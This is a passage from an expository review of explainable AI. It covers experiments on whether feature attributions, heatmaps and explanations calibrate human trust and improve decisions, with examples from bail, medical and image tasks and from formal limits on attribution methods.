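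People can rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it, because reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. A nurse with no time to check a tool may follow it despite her doubts, while a doctor confident in their own judgment may trust the same tool but ignore it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several other studies in which people's questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour.

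Some results about explanations may conflict because the studies measured trust differently. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan found that explanations increased trust in a model that detects fake hotel reviews, which they measured as the share of predictions that people followed. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and found that explaining a university admissions algorithm did not affect trust. Both findings could be right, since following a model's predictions is different from reporting trust in it. Asking people whether they would deploy a model is closer to a questionnaire than to a measure of behaviour, because their answer has no consequences for them.

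### One bail model, four descriptions

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students whether they would deploy a model for bail decisions. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial, based on the risk that they will flee or commit another crime. The students all knew at least something about this process. In a preliminary survey, 47 of them marked which of 37 features of defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They objected most to race and gender. The features they most wanted the model to use were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

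Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored the two features they wanted included. The model consisted of if-then rules that a person could read, so the researchers could show some students how it really worked. Each of 41 students saw either these rules or one of three explanations of the model, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

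| What the students saw | Race and gender mentioned | Jail and court history mentioned | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation A | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation B | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation C | No | Yes | 88% |

The model was the same in all four cases, so the differences in trust cannot reflect how trustworthy it was. The students' written reasons mostly concerned race and gender. They reacted sensibly to what they saw, since nearly all of them rejected the model when they knew it used race and gender. But an explanation that omitted those features could still mislead them, even though they knew the subject well.

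Checking how often the explanations agreed with the model would not have helped either, because all three gave the same prediction as the model for 97% to 99% of the defendants in the test data. Rules that don't use race can match the model this often because other features in the data are correlated with race.

With about ten students in each group, the two lowest percentages probably represent one student each, and the difference between 70% and 88% means little. But the gap between roughly 10% and at least 70% is too large to attribute to chance. The explanations were sets of rules for the whole model, so the study does not directly test feature scores for single predictions. However, researchers later found that people can also manipulate attribution methods to hide what a model uses.

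Six other students could explore different explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but it makes sense that users would do better if they could ask about race directly instead of having to notice that an explanation never mentions it.

### Explanations with no content

In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said they were in a rush, and 93% if the person said they had to make copies, which explained nothing. With a larger request, a real reason worked better than an empty one.

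In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with a simulated diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, and another got real ones describing how the app used calories and nutritional values and how certain it was. The third group got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm".

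| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The real explanations had a small advantage, since six people in that group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebo group. But most of the increase in trust came without any information about how the app worked.

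The placebo, however, also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The group without explanations apparently saw only that the app recommended the salad. The promise may therefore account for some of the effect, which was also measured in small groups of ten.

Eiband and colleagues suggested that researchers compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. Otherwise they cannot tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence. None of the trust experiments of 2016 and 2017 included a placebo group.

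Empty explanations do not always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some of them saw an AI's prediction with a bogus explanation, one that was plausible but had low faithfulness. Fewer people followed the AI with this explanation than with none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. The results may differ because most people have opinions about songs but would struggle to check a calorie calculation.

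### When people can see the model's mistakes

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the model and the explanation. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The worst was a copy of the best, trained on reversed labels.

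Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random. When the classifiers received only the important words, they gave the same answers as before for at least 97% of the tweets, compared with 72% to 77% for the random words. The important words were therefore reasonably faithful explanations. The table shows the average trust scores of the 286 valid participants on a 19-item questionnaire.

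| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Important words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation raised trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggested that even faithful highlights can disappoint people, because a classifier relies on statistical patterns where people expect human reasons. Explanations probably mattered so much less here than in the bail study because these participants could compare every answer with their own, whereas the law students had only a description of the model.

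People's behaviour followed a different pattern. With the best classifier, people in Papenmeier and colleagues' study gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one in 36% of possible cases when the important words were highlighted, 17% when random words were highlighted and 6% when there was no explanation. The group with no explanation, which reported the most trust, was therefore misled least often. But this classifier made about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had only about one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues called the results of this measure ambiguous.

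In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. People reported more trust when the scores were accurate. Explanations made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores, but people who saw explanations stayed closer to the inaccurate ones. The researchers had expected the explanations to make the errors easier to notice.

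### Saliency maps and knowing when a network is right

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested five attribution methods on people: Grad-CAM, its predecessor CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad. By "attention" they meant the saliency maps these methods produce, not the attention weights of text networks. They measured trust by whether people could tell which pictures a network would label correctly. If the network gets 60 pictures right and 40 wrong, someone who expects it to be right on 45 of the 60 and wrong on 10 of the 40 scores 75% for justified trust and 25% for justified distrust. These scores come closer to measuring calibrated trust than a questionnaire does.

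The 180 participants, who had no background in computer vision, were divided into nine groups and learned about a network that identified birds. Five groups saw saliency maps, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw only the pictures and the network's predictions. None of the saliency map groups did significantly better than the group without explanations.

Two other kinds of explanation did help. One measured how much a concept such as stripes contributed to a label, and the other showed what would have to change in a picture for the network to change its label. The test could therefore detect an improvement, which makes the result for saliency maps more convincing. But Akula and Zhu did not print the trust scores, and with about 20 people per group they could have missed a small benefit.

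Akula and Zhu also repeated the main idea of the 2016 Grad-CAM experiment by asking people to rate the reliability of three networks on pictures that all three had labelled correctly. Saliency maps helped people judge reliability no more than having no explanation did. The crowd workers in 2016 did better, but they saw Guided Backpropagation's sharp-edged maps, which Akula and Zhu did not use, so the workers may have been responding to the edges.

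People also found the maps less useful than the other explanations. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated the usefulness of the five attribution methods between 1.5 and 2.1, and that of the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

### Pooled results

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. In a study where half the participants get an explanation, this correlation means that their trust is on average about 0.4 standard deviations higher than that of the other half. About 66% of them would then report more trust than the average person without an explanation. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in one place and weak in another. "Weak" seems more accurate, since explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation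 in trust.

The narrow confidence interval describes the average over all studies and is a poor guide to the effect of any particular explanation. About 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis estimated, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. An explanation might therefore have almost no effect on trust or a fairly substantial one, depending on the system, the users and how researchers measure trust.

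Explanations can raise reported trust on average without helping anyone make better decisions. Another meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that AI advice with explanations improved performance only a little more than AI advice alone.

### Why higher average trust is not a success

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 70 right and 30 wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare how a user might respond with no explanation and with each of two explanations.

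| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Total accepted | Correctly accepted or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 65 | 65 |
| Explanation A | 60 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 88 | 62 |
| Explanation B | 60 of 70 | 5 of 30 | 65 | 85 |

Explanation A makes the user accept many more predictions, but most of the additional ones are wrong, so the user's judgement gets slightly worse. Explanation B greatly improves the user's judgement without changing the number of predictions accepted. A would still rank higher in a study that measured only average trust. By the same standard, the best explanation of the bail model would be the one that persuaded 88% of the students to deploy it, when nearly all of them would otherwise have rejected it.

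Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, proposed measuring trust with counts like these and combining them into a single score from 0 to 1. That score can hide the problem again. In one of their examples, a model gets 757 of 809 predictions right, and a user who accepts every prediction without thinking scores 0.97, although the separate counts show that this user accepted all 52 wrong ones.

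The habit of treating more trust as better is older than LIME. Davis and colleagues trace it to developers of recommender systems in the 2000s, who understood their systems and wanted a sceptical public to accept them. One paper from 2006 discussed "trust-inducing interfaces". Trying to increase trust makes some sense if developers already know that the system works, but much less for neural networks, whose developers also need to find out when the network fails.

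Davis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people expected a system to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in only 42.9%. Any explanation that raised these people's trust further would have made their expectations less accurate. Davis and colleagues recommend measuring trust only in long-term studies of whole systems in real use, where people have had time to learn how reliable a system is.

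## Whether attributions improve people's decisions

If explanations calibrate trust, people who see them should follow a model's correct outputs more often and its wrong outputs less often. Researchers can test this without asking anyone about trust. They give people a task with known answers, show everyone the model's output but only some of them the explanation, and compare how often each group decides correctly.

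People may accept more outputs without judging them any better, as in the earlier invented example. Whether their accuracy then rises or falls depends on how accurate the model is. The next table, also invented, is for a yes/no task, where rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. The model gets 80 of 100 cases right.

| | Outputs followed | Right decisions where the model is right | Right decisions where the model is wrong | All right decisions |
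|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68 | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 72 |
| Persuasive explanation | 84 | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72 |

The persuasive explanation makes people follow the model much more often, but their accuracy stays the same because they make eight more correct decisions when the model is right and eight fewer when it is wrong.

The same explanation would appear to help if the model were more accurate. If the model were right in 95 cases and people followed its right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, the persuasive explanation would raise their right decisions from about 74 to about 82. They would still do worse than someone who accepted every output. Davis and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well people do alone, how well the model does alone, and how well the two do together, both with and without the explanation.

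### When people and the model are equally good

In many of the early experiments with positive results, the model was much more accurate than its users. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy, and found that in each of them the model was more accurate alone than with a person involved. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone got 87.0%.

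Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Crowd workers either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. LIME chose which words to highlight in the reviews. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, was among the researchers. No automatic method gave sensible explanations for the law questions, so the researchers used short written arguments.

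In one study, researchers compared explanations with simply showing people the model's answer and its confidence as a percentage. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right. With the model's answer and confidence they got 89%, better than either people or the model alone. Adding LIME's highlights gave 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Highlights that a researcher had picked by hand did no better than automatic ones, so the quality of the attributions is probably not the main reason the explanations didn't help.

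On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the "persuasive" row of the table. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than the confidence group when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggested that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes about books and relied on it less after seeing a few.

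The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model was unsure. As intended, people then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. To become more accurate, they also had to work out which of the uncertain answers were wrong.

### Heatmaps against similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, ran a similar test with images. They showed 320 people a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. It was wrong for two thirds of the images in the pool, half of which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. Some people saw nothing else. Others also saw one of these:

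- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence in the label
- a map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object and knows nothing about the network
- the three training images of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the photograph

The table shows how often people judged the label correctly, for ordinary ImageNet pictures and for a harder set with 120 breeds of dog.

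| Shown with the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM helped people no more than a map that ignored the network, so any information it gave about the network was of little use for this task. On ImageNet, similar pictures helped significantly more than Grad-CAM. On dog images, people did significantly worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation than with the confidence score alone. Most people know what a pot looks like, but few can tell two closely related dog breeds apart, even with examples.

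Heatmaps look better if one leaves out the altered images and weights the rest by how common easy and hard cases are in ImageNet. People with heatmaps then got up to 88.8% right, compared with 84.8% for those with only the confidence score. But the heatmaps made without using the network also helped, so drawing attention to the object may account for some of the gain. On dog images, with the same weighting, people with heatmaps did worse than a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence.

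Papers on new methods often judge a map by how closely it fits around the object. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether maps with a closer fit led to better decisions, and found that the correlation was never higher than 0.22.

### A model with nothing hidden

An attribution might fail to help people because it misrepresents the network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ruled out this explanation by using a linear model and showing people its actual weights. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the full formula.

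People who saw a formula with only two features, bathrooms and floor area, were better at guessing what price the model would give. They did not follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for this apartment was much too high. Anyone who read the formula could have worked this out, but people who saw it corrected the estimate less than people who did not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average.

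The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and all four experiments used the same kind of model. The finding is still a problem for the whole case for attributions, since even a perfectly faithful explanation can make people worse at catching mistakes. This may be because they study the formula instead of the apartment.

### Clinicians

Doctors have the expertise that most of these participants lacked. Rory Sayres and colleagues (2019) gave ophthalmologists a network's predictions and Integrated Gradients heatmaps while they graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. According to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the assistance made their grading more accurate overall, but less accurate for patients without the disease. A heatmap that marks a few spots on a healthy retina might well make a doctor suspect disease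 there. The doctors also became faster and more confident with experience, which would be a disadvantage when the assistance misled them.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test of SmoothGrad in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The surgeons saw the heatmaps last, when they had also had the most practice. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review judged to have a low risk of bias.

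Some clinical studies find a benefit. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice they saw was correct. Anything that made them follow the advice more would have improved their accuracy, so the result does not show whether the explanations helped them judge when to trust the advice or just persuaded them to follow it.

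Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how wrong advice affects diagnosis. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary model in some cases and from a deliberately biased one in others. One bias was to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

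| Help from the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the ordinary one did good, and the heatmaps reduced that harm by only about two points. This reduction was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a true benefit of up to seven points. This is the most relevant of the clinical results because the inventors of attribution methods hoped people would use them to catch biased models.

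### Pooled results

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People generally did better with an AI than without one, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, probably because they could then tell when to overrule it. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

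The pooled studies used many kinds of explanation, so they are only indirect evidence about attributions. The two 2026 results described earlier, from the meta-analysis of XAI-based decision support and the experiment with job applicants, are similar.

### Finding faults before a model is used

Developers were the first to use attributions, and they have a different task. They want to know whether a network has a fault, and they can look at many predictions before anyone relies on the network.

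In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created such a fault on purpose by putting every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network could tell pictures of empty sky from empty forest with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The attribution methods they tested highlighted the background.

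Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling networks that identify animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and said whether they would recommend selling the network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
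| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the network that relied on backgrounds lower than the sound network, as they should have, but those who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the two the same. Opinions of the background network varied widely. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the network. Testers rejected the network with the wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

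In *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021), Shen and Huang recall an earlier experiment of theirs in which people who saw saliency maps were worse at making sense of an image network's mistakes. They suspect that many explanations do not address what users want to know. Users often ask why a model chose one answer instead of a similar one, but only three of 218 papers on explaining language models dealt with such questions, while about 44% of the research used feature attribution.

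### Faults that nobody suspects

The fault in the wolf and husky experiment was unusually easy to find, because snow is visible in the photographs and is obviously not part of a wolf. Other faults are harder to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that detected hip fractures partly by recognising the type of scanner. The scanner does not appear in the X-ray, so a developer who had never thought about scanners would probably not recognise its influence in a heatmap.

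To study such cases, they trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a spurious feature (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To check whether a network relied on the feature, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the class with the feature, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

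When the tag was in the picture, the faulty network's attribution maps highlighted it. But a developer who does not suspect the tag may only look at pictures without one. For those pictures, the researchers compared the maps from faulty and normal networks and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their results are less clear, because the maps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did change. The similarity was mostly between 0.3 and 0.4, which the researchers describe as weak. A developer, though, has only one network and cannot tell how its maps would look without the fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

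The maps also gave false alarms, because they tended to highlight the tag in a picture even for normal networks that did not rely on it. A developer could therefore blame a harmless feature and miss the real problem.

In a final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed networks on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious features. One group saw SmoothGrad maps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a concept named by the user, such as "stripes", affects a prediction. A third saw the most influential training pictures, and a fourth saw only the network's predictions. These are the median ratings.

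| Shown with the predictions | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty network, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that attributions can confirm a visible fault that a developer already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one.

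The ratings for SmoothGrad are somewhat more encouraging than this conclusion. People who saw its maps rated the faulty network one point lower than the normal one, with or without a warning, while people who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. The maps seem to have made people hesitate. But they still gave the faulty network a 3, the middle of the scale, and a company could easily sell a network with that rating.

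Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about faults than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks for each of three spurious features in simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the feature was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image.

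This shows that heatmaps carry traces of a fault, often ones that people cannot perceive, but not that anyone could find an unknown fault this way. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of dozens of networks with the same fault, each labelled as faulty, and a developer with such a collection would already know what to look for.

### Where explanations might still help

One reply to these results is that an explanation helps if it makes the answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In difficult mazes, people who saw an explanation followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw only the answer. Tracing a highlighted route to see whether it runs into a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze.

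Few heatmaps are like this. A bright patch on a dog's head does not help anyone check the dog's breed. Highlighted words in a review are easier to check, but if they all support the model's answer, a reader may stop there and miss a negative ending. Bansal and colleagues suspected this had happened in their pilot study. Similar pictures give people something to compare, and they helped on ImageNet, where people could see the differences. Davis and colleagues also cite an experiment on identifying trees from their leaves, in which the explanations were again examples from the training data rather than attributions. People with these explanations did better than both the model alone and people who saw only the model's answers.

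Another reply is that people should think before they see the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every apartment's price before introducing the model. Those who then saw the model's formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not, but they were no better either. Warning people that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms had much the same effect.

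Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, got a more positive result by making people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. People followed wrong answers less often with these designs than when they saw the answer with an explanation. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that went by customer satisfaction might well remove them. A busy clinic might also lack the time for them.

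The most promising use is probably auditing, where someone examines the model itself instead of taking its advice. An auditor can choose which cases to look at, and a false alarm wastes time rather than harming a patient. Crowd workers, for example, used attributions to remove irrelevant words from the newsgroup classifier, which then became more accurate on new web pages. Auditors still have to confirm anything they infer from an attribution map. To test directly whether the network relies on a highlighted hospital tag, they can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change.

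## What an attribution cannot establish, and the case for interpretable models

An auditor can test a model directly by pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray and checking whether the output changes. Reading an attribution would be quicker, but even a stable attribution, computed exactly as defined, leaves many questions about the model open. The auditor would learn even less from it about the patients.

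### One score, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has one input feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Compare two such models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give x a score of 1 in both. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the slope of g, which is 3 − 4x. This slope falls linearly from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so its average is 1.

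At this input, f is increasing and g is decreasing. Suppose x is an applicant's savings and the output is a credit score. Raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.88. An applicant who took the attribution of 1 as advice to save more would therefore improve their credit score under f but reduce it under g.

The slope at the input can take any value without changing the score. The function x + kx(1 − x) equals 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input for every k, but its slope at the input is 1 − k. Setting k to 0 gives f, and setting it to 2 gives g. Without the first x, the function is kx(1 − x), which gets a score of zero even though its slope at the input is −k. A zero score therefore does not show that a model ignores a feature.

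The same trick works with many features. If a model's first feature has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, adding kx₁(1 − x₁) to the model changes none of the scores from Integrated Gradients, or from SHAP with the same fixed baseline, whatever k is. The added term depends only on x₁ and is zero at both the baseline and the input, so both methods give every feature a score of zero for it, and by linearity these zeros are added to the original scores.

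*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proved a general version. It covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and every "moderately rich" class of models, including neural networks. Roughly, a class is rich enough if its models can behave in opposite ways near the input and offset the difference elsewhere.

Bilodeau and colleagues treated the reader of an attribution as someone running a test. The reader has a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output is rising at this input, and answers it by applying some rule to the scores. Since f and g have the same score, the rule must give yes with the same probability p for both. The correct answer is yes for f and no for g, so the rule is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored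 the attribution and guessed. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a better total across a rich class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues applied this to describing a model's behaviour near an input, to identifying spurious features, and to recourse, which means working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

This result is about the worst case and doesn't establish how many real networks behave like g. For models of the form ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from the same bell curve, the score (a + b) and the slope at the input (a + 2b) differ in sign only about 10% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues found another simple class in which the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. So SHAP may do much better than guessing on a particular network, but the user usually can't tell from the scores whether it does.

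SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the theorem's requirements, but the theorem limits what people can conclude from their scores. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The theorem exempts linear models, whose slope is the same everywhere. It also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which are not complete, and these correctly predict the effect of a very small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question first and then running the model to answer it. Someone who wants to know whether saving a tenth more would help can run the model with x = 1.1. To find out whether the output rises for most changes of up to a tenth, they can try many such changes and count how often it rises. A reliable answer may take many runs, about 20,000 in one of their calculations,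 which requires little compute for a credit model but a lot for a very large network. The user also has to know what question to test, and attributions appealed to people partly because they seemed to make this step unnecessary.

### Right about the model, misleading about the world

Suppose one feature is a signal plus noise, and a second feature is the noise alone:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

Suppose a model has to predict y from two features, x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise unrelated to y. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and gives y exactly. If y is 1 and n is 3, the features are 4 and 3. With a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give them scores of +4 and −3. The second feature gets a large score even though nobody could learn anything about y from it on its own.

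A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) discuss nearly the same example and add a medical one. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A model will then predict the disease better if it compares each patient's blood pressure with what is normal at that age.

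In an invented example, normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model outputs the amount by which a patient's pressure exceeds normal. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 130 gets an output of 0 and can serve as the baseline. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 150 gets an output of 10, and the attribution is +20 for blood pressure and −10 for age. A doctor might well conclude that old age protects against the disease, but age has no association with the disease in this example. In the pneumonia data, by contrast, patients with asthma did die less often.

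A suppressor can even outweigh the feature it corrects. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the label affects only the first of two features, but the noise in the two is correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in their illustration, and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the uninformative feature slightly more weight than the informative one. Using the uninformative feature raises the model's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%.

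LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients and LRP all give nonzero scores to suppressors. Removal tests cannot detect this problem because removing x₂ makes predictions worse, so a high score for x₂ passes the test.

This complicates using attributions to look for discrimination. Suppose an attribution method gives sex a nonzero score in a hiring model. The model may be favouring men, or it may be correcting for a test on which women do worse for reasons unrelated to the job. Removing sex from the model would stop the favouritism in the first case but put women at an unfair disadvantage in the second.

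Haufe and colleagues consider it a fault if a method can give a significant score to a feature that isn't associated with the target. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a score of zero for x₂ would misdescribe the model. Editing x₂ in the record from 3 to 5 while leaving x₁ at 4 lowers the output from 1 to −1. If the noise itself rises from 3 to 5, x₁ rises with it to 6 and the output stays at 1. An explanation should show x₂ as important to a developer deciding which inputs the model needs, but not to a doctor looking for signs of disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose, and want researchers to define the purpose before they design the method.

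Pattern, a method designed for the doctor's question, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the output equals y, which is unrelated to x₂, so Pattern correctly assigns no importance to x₂. It can do this because it uses the data as well as the model. Most attribution methods make little or no use of the data, even though the same weights can mean quite different things in different datasets.

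### When the methods disagree

Users who don't know what an attribution method measures may run several and hope the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods in their work at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed.

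Nearly all of them thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One of them had seen one explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial of a loan and another in which it counted against denial, and said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second.

Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and savings, the feature agreement is 2/3 and the rank agreement is 0.

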